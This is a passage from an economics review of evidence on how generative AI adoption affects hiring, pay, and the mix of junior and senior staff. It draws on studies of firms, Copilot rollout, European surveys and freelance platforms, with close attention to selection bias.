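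Changes in who is employed can distort average pay, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at people who stayed with the same firm. Their base pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed occupations, and this was not limited to young workers. But starting pay for older recruits rose slightly faster in exposed jobs. Tucker found that young people's earnings growth slowed slightly in the most exposed industries. These differences are small, and for experienced workers they point in opposite directions, so the pay data so far offer little support for the idea that AI has made experienced workers' labor more valuable.

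Some workers may gain by changing occupation. In Denmark, chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation by the end of 2024, especially into IT support or office work. The earnings of users who moved grew by 12 percentage points more than the earnings of other employed Danes. AI may have helped them do work for which they previously lacked the expertise. But people often change jobs because they have a better offer, and some may have started using chatbots only after they moved. Too few users moved to raise the average earnings of chatbot users.

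## Whom do firms and clients hire once they use AI?

Firms that adopt generative AI tend to hire fewer junior staff. Some studies also find that they employ more experienced people, but this may be because growing companies adopt AI sooner. Clients who used to pay freelancers for writing or translation often buy less of it. These findings are based on which firms use AI or what they spend on it, rather than on exposure scores.

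### Junior and senior staff

Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, analysed 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. They counted a company as an adopter if its job postings involved using generative AI, and compared adopters' foreign affiliates with similar affiliates of other companies.

Looking at affiliates abroad should reduce the selection problem. An American company may adopt AI because business at home is booming, and the boom would lead it to hire more people anyway. Its Brazilian subsidiary is less likely to be booming for the same reason, so a change in hiring there is better evidence of AI's effect. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because a multinational with a successful product may be growing everywhere.

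Junior workers' share of the workforce fell at the adopters' affiliates, mainly because senior employment grew. Over the five years to March 2026, senior employment rose 6.7 percent, junior employment fell 3 percent and the junior share fell 1.9 percentage points, according to Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026). For example, an affiliate that started with 28 junior and 72 senior employees would end up with about 27 juniors and 77 seniors, and its junior share would drop from 28 to 26 percent. If the number of seniors had stayed at 72, the share would have dropped by only 0.6 points.

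Chandar and Klein Teeselink use a model to divide the change into a productivity effect on the whole firm and a change in the tasks it gives to each group. They estimate modest gains in productivity and total employment, but call the evidence for both only suggestive. They are more confident that the mix of staff changed, and describe AI in exposed occupations as "labor saving for junior workers and labor expanding for seniors".

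Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) studied 285,000 American firms and nearly 62 million workers, using résumés and job advertisements from 2015 to 2025. They counted a firm as an AI adopter if it advertised for "AI integrators", workers hired to put generative AI to use in the firm. From the first quarter of 2023, junior employment at adopters fell sharply relative to other firms, while senior employment kept rising. The junior decline came mainly from reduced hiring, as departures rose little.

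Both studies find that adopters' workforces became more senior, but they differ on how this happened. Hosseini and Lichtinger emphasise the loss of junior jobs, which is evidence of substitution. Chandar and Klein Teeselink emphasise the growth of senior jobs, which is evidence of complementarity if AI caused it. As with the older task scores, a change in shares alone cannot distinguish substitution from complementarity.

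They also share a weakness, which is that only firms that are recruiting can advertise jobs that involve AI. A firm that buys AI licences for its existing staff and hires nobody would count as a non-adopter, which makes adopters look more like growing firms than they are.

Not everyone finds that juniors fare worse. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites research showing that online job advertisements fell in occupations exposed to AI after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for junior posts than for senior ones.

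### Did growing firms adopt first?

*AI Is Creating More Jobs For Experienced Workers* (International Business Times, 2026) reports a raw comparison by Revelio Labs, a company that compiles data from professional profiles. Since late 2022, headcount at American firms that adopted AI has grown 27 percent more than at non-adopters. Senior employment at the adopters grew by 31 percent and junior employment by 6 percent.

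Selection could easily explain why adopters grow faster. It could also explain part of the shift towards senior staff, because junior employees get promoted. Suppose a firm normally hires 20 juniors a year and promotes them after three years, so it has 60 juniors at any time. In the boom year of 2021 it hires 40 and then goes back to 20. It has 80 juniors until 2024, when it promotes the 2021 recruits. Its junior staff then falls by a quarter and it gains 40 senior employees instead of the usual 20, even if it has never used AI.

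Something like this boom did happen at the firms that later adopted AI. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) studied 5,414 large firms in the Americas and Europe that together employ 38 percent of American programmers. All of them already used GitHub, a platform for storing and reviewing code. In January 2023 GitHub launched a business version of Copilot, an assistant that suggests code and answers questions about it. Firms that later bought this version had increased their technical hiring much more than the others in 2021 and cut it more steeply in 2022, before the launch.

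To separate Copilot's effect from this history, they used the dates when each firm was due to review its GitHub contract. A large firm needs its lawyers, security staff and buyers to approve new software, and a scheduled review brings them together. GitHub and its customers had set the dates before Copilot's launch. A firm with a review in March 2023 therefore had a chance to buy Copilot earlier than one with a review in November, for reasons that had little to do with its hiring plans.

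A year after their review, firms were about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for a review. They also hired about 51 technical staff a quarter instead of 55. If the reviews affected hiring only through Copilot, the whole decline came from the minority of firms that adopted it because of their review. Raymond and Dillon estimate that technical hiring at those firms fell by 29 percent, to about 39 people a quarter.

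Simpler comparisons of the same firms give very different answers.

| Comparison | Technical hiring | Technical headcount |
|---|---|---|
| Each adopter before and after it bought Copilot | −5.1 percent | +1.8 percent |
| Adopters and non-adopters, before and after ChatGPT's release | −10.1 percent | +6.7 percent |
| Firms with earlier and later contract reviews | −29 percent | No detectable change |

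In the second row, a researcher would conclude that AI destroys jobs from the data on hiring, but that it creates them from the data on headcount. Both results partly reflect the boom, because adopters' hiring fell from a higher level and the people they had hired in 2021 were still on the payroll.

The contract reviews also support the finding about juniors. At firms that adopted Copilot because of a review, hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40 percent, while hiring of experienced ones did not change. Hiring of juniors for technical jobs with less coding did not clearly change either. Before Copilot, 72 percent of junior technical recruits went into code-heavy roles, and the estimates imply that adoption reduced that share to 52 percent.

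Experienced engineers became more valuable relative to juniors, but firms became choosier rather than hiring more of them. New recruits to experienced software engineering jobs had about 1.3 more years of potential experience and were 4.7 percentage points more likely to have a postgraduate degree. Firms filled as many of these posts from their own staff as before, but recruited about 13 percent fewer people from outside. So the study best protected against selection bias finds that AI clearly substitutes for junior coders, but complements senior ones only in the relative sense that Autor and colleagues used in 2003.

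Several checks make another cause less likely. Contract reviews before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring, and reviews after it had no effect on the hiring of accountants and other non-technical professionals. Larger firms tended to have earlier reviews, but allowing for different trends by firm size did not change the results. Dillon works at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, but the company is unlikely to have wanted a finding that hiring fell.

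The estimates cover one product in its first year or so at each firm. A firm may need longer than that to develop new software and hire experienced people to run it, so the growth in senior employment that Chandar and Klein Teeselink report over a longer period may still be real. The young engineers may also have found work at smaller employers, which the study does not cover.

### European firms that use AI

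The European Central Bank surveyed about 5,000 firms in 2025, and two thirds said their employees used AI. Lebastard and Sondermann (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, report no significant difference in hiring or firing between those firms and the rest. Firms that used AI heavily were about 4 percent more likely to be taking on staff, and firms that invested in AI were nearly 2 percent more likely. Small firms accounted for the difference.

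The growth came from firms that used AI for research and innovation. Firms that used it to reduce labour costs hired less and laid off more, but only 15 percent of users gave that as a reason. A firm that wants to expand may well spend money on research, AI and new staff all at once, in which case AI did not cause the hiring.

Lebastard and Sondermann adjust for each firm's size, turnover, profits and outlook, which should remove some of this selection. The adjustment may also remove some of AI's effect, because a firm whose sales rise thanks to AI looks like one that was doing well anyway. The survey does not show which kinds of worker the firms hired.

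Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), researchers at Denmark's central bank, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about small firms in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*. They used monthly wage records to follow firms that first reported using AI in 2023. They estimated each firm's employment trend in 2021 and 2022, then measured how far employment later departed from it. By late 2025, employment at adopters had fallen about 11 percent further behind its trend than at similar firms that did not use AI.

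The whole gap came from adopters with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time staff, where employment fell about 15 percent behind. These firms hired fewer people but did not dismiss more. Across all adopters, employment fell 25 percent below trend in the occupations most exposed to AI and 7 percent below in the others, with a sharper decline among young graduates. Wages did not change. Total employment at larger adopters stayed on trend, but shifted away from exposed occupations.

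The two results can both be true because they rest on different comparisons. A small firm's staff might have grown by 8 percent a year before it adopted AI and by 5 percent afterwards, while the staff of a firm that never used AI grew by 2 percent throughout. A survey taken after adoption would show the AI user growing faster than the other firm, but a comparison with each firm's own past would show that the AI user's growth had slowed while the other's had not.

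A weakness of the Danish method is that it takes the trend from only two years, when economies were recovering from the pandemic. If the small adopters had grown unusually fast in those years, they might have fallen behind their trend even without AI, because fast growth rarely lasts. Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, since a firm may decide on its technology and staffing together.

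They also calculate that adoption accounts for only about a quarter of the relative decline in Denmark's AI-exposed industries. The rest occurs because those industries have more shrinking firms of every kind, including firms that do not use AI. The studies in the previous section that compare industries or occupations could therefore attribute to AI a decline that has other causes.

Firms in these studies adjust mainly through hiring, and surveys of employers show the same pattern. The Federal Reserve (2026) cites regional surveys by its New York branch in which very few firms reported laying people off because of AI over the past year, though more expected to do so or to hire less.

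### When AI takes over a few tasks

Firm-level data can also show why an exposed job survives. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, studied American firms from 2010 to 2023, mostly before generative AI. They used the résumés of employees who built AI systems to identify what each firm used AI for, and compared those uses with the tasks in each occupation. When a task became one standard deviation more exposed at a firm, the firm's demand for the related skills fell by about 2 percent relative to other skills.

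How AI affects an occupation depends both on the average exposure of its tasks and on whether that exposure is concentrated in a few tasks or spread across all of them. Suppose two jobs each have four equally long tasks, and AI can do a quarter of the work in each job. In the first, it does a quarter of every task, as a customer service chatbot might. In the second, it does all of one task, such as filing expense reports, and none of the others. Only the second worker can move her time to tasks unaffected by AI. This shift resembles the focus mechanism in Gans and Goldfarb's model.

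Over five years, an occupation lost about 14.5 percent of its share of the firm's employment if its average exposure was one standard deviation higher, and gained about 7.5 percent if its exposure was one standard deviation more concentrated. An occupation one standard deviation higher on both measures would therefore have lost roughly 7 percent.

The third influence is the growth of the firm. Firms that adopted AI gained revenue, profits and staff, including staff in exposed occupations. Within firms, employment in highly exposed jobs near the top of the pay scale fell by about 3 percent relative to the least exposed jobs. But these jobs were more common at the firms that adopted AI and grew, so their share of total employment rose slightly. AI could do little of the work of kitchen and serving staff, but their share of employment fell because their employers seldom adopted AI and grew more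 slowly.

Hampole and colleagues dealt with selection by looking at where each firm had usually recruited. If a bank has long hired from a university that starts producing many AI specialists, AI becomes cheaper for that bank than for a rival that recruits elsewhere, regardless of either bank's prospects. This method produced estimates of AI's effect on firm growth about 30 percent larger than those from a simple comparison. The researchers think this is because the main adopters were large, profitable firms, which usually grow slowly. Selection therefore hid some of the growth that AI caused, whereas at GitHub's customers it created an appearance of growth.

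These results are the best evidence that a productivity effect inside firms can offset displacement. But a firm may grow by taking customers from its rivals, and the study of adopters does not include the jobs lost at those rivals. The systems in use before 2023 were also usually built for one purpose. When a language model can help with most of an office worker's tasks, exposure is spread across more of them, which is worse for the worker in this economic model.

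Employers can respond to AI by changing what a job contains. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, used a language model to extract the tasks from 9.4 million American job advertisements and judge which tasks generative AI could speed up. From the third quarter of 2023, advertised work became less exposed to AI in this sense. About 52 percent of the decline came from firms advertising fewer of the exposed jobs, and 39 percent from firms asking for different tasks in the same kind of job. The rest came from the two changes together.

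For senior posts, the shift between jobs accounted for 71 percent of the change, while junior posts changed both through that shift and through changes in the tasks within jobs. So a junior analyst hired in 2025 may have the same title as one hired in 2022 but do less drafting and summarising, which a count of junior staff would miss. Job advertisements are an imperfect record of these changes in tasks, however, because employers may stop mentioning a task that they still expect people to do.

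### Freelancers and contractors

Substitution is easiest to see where clients buy one piece of work at a time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which writing jobs on an online labour platform fell by 2 percent, and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 percent, in the four months after ChatGPT's release. If the number of jobs per writer also fell by 2 percent, average earnings per job fell by about 3 percent.

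Later research found larger changes. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) cites a study in which demand for freelance skills that AI can replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20 to 50 percent. Demand for freelance machine-learning programmers rose by 24 percent, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. AI therefore complemented some freelancers, but translators cannot quickly become machine-learning programmers.

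Stevens works for Ramp, a company that handles other firms' cards and bills, and used its payment records from 2021 to 2025 to study what those firms spent on contractors and AI. Among firms that had paid for online contractors before ChatGPT, the share of spending that went to platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr fell from 0.66 percent to 0.14 percent, while the share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 percent. More than half of the firms that had used contractors in the second quarter of 2022 paid for none three years later.

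He then compared firms by how heavily they had relied on contractors. In the most reliant group, firms spent only 3 cents more on AI for each dollar less they spent on contractors. In the next group, they spent 30 cents more. He thinks the true rate lies between the two.

The 3 cents is not necessarily what it costs to have AI do a dollar's worth of a contractor's work. The firm may have given the work to an employee who uses AI, in which case her time is part of the cost. It may have paid Google or Microsoft, whose AI services could not be separated from their other products in the records. Or it may no longer have needed the work.

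Some of the decline also comes from how the sample was chosen. Every firm in it was paying contractors in the first half of 2022, so some were bound to finish their projects and stop, while firms that started using contractors later are not in the data. Comparing heavy and light users of contractors does not solve this, because the heaviest users have the most room to cut back. Stevens also notes that the heaviest users' spending was unusually high at the end of 2021, before the tools arrived. His result points in the same direction as the studies of freelance platforms, but the 3 cents is too uncertain to treat as the price of replacing a person.

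Frey and Llanos-Paredes's research on translators avoids several of these problems. It concerns Google Translate, which people used long before ChatGPT and the hiring boom of 2021, and it covers translators' employment in whole local labour markets, not just hiring by one platform's clients. People presumably use Google Translate most where they have the most to translate, and demand for translators should also be higher in those places. This would hide part of the fall in translators' employment there.

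The lower demand for language skills that they found in other occupations may do less harm to workers than it does to translators, because language is most of a translator's job. A sales representative who speaks Spanish still has to visit customers and negotiate prices after a machine takes over her emails, so she may lose the extra pay for her Spanish but keep her job.

### Why clients and employers respond differently

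A client who orders a translation no longer needs the translator once a machine can produce the text. An employer who automates the same task can redesign the employee's job, since she has other work to do. Dismissing an employee is also slower and more expensive than ending a freelancer's work, and most of the firms in these studies recruited fewer people rather than dismissing staff.

The two kinds of study may also capture different effects of the same decision. Suppose a software company pays freelancers $5,000 a month to translate its help pages into five languages. It switches to AI, expands to 20 languages, and hires an experienced editor to manage the translations and check the important ones. Data from a freelance platform would show only the loss of $5,000 a month in work, while data on the company's staff would show an AI adopter that had hired a senior employee.

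If this explanation is right, the jobs inside firms that most resemble a series of separate orders should shrink first. The contract reviews at GitHub's customers make it possible to test this without relying on which firms chose to adopt Copilot. Hiring fell for junior coders, who often write pieces of software that someone else has specified. It held up for juniors in technical jobs with less coding and for experienced engineers, who also decide what to build. Raymond and Dillon also found no sign that Copilot led firms to send more of this work to India. If anything, hiring slowed somewhat more there than at headquarters.

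The explanation is weaker for the growth of senior employment. Selection can produce that growth through both expansion and promotion, and when contract dates determine who adopts AI, the growth does not appear in the first year. The foreign affiliates are the strongest evidence that it is real. A convincing test would follow adopters for longer and count promotions separately from new recruits, because a firm can gain senior staff by promoting its last large intake of juniors.
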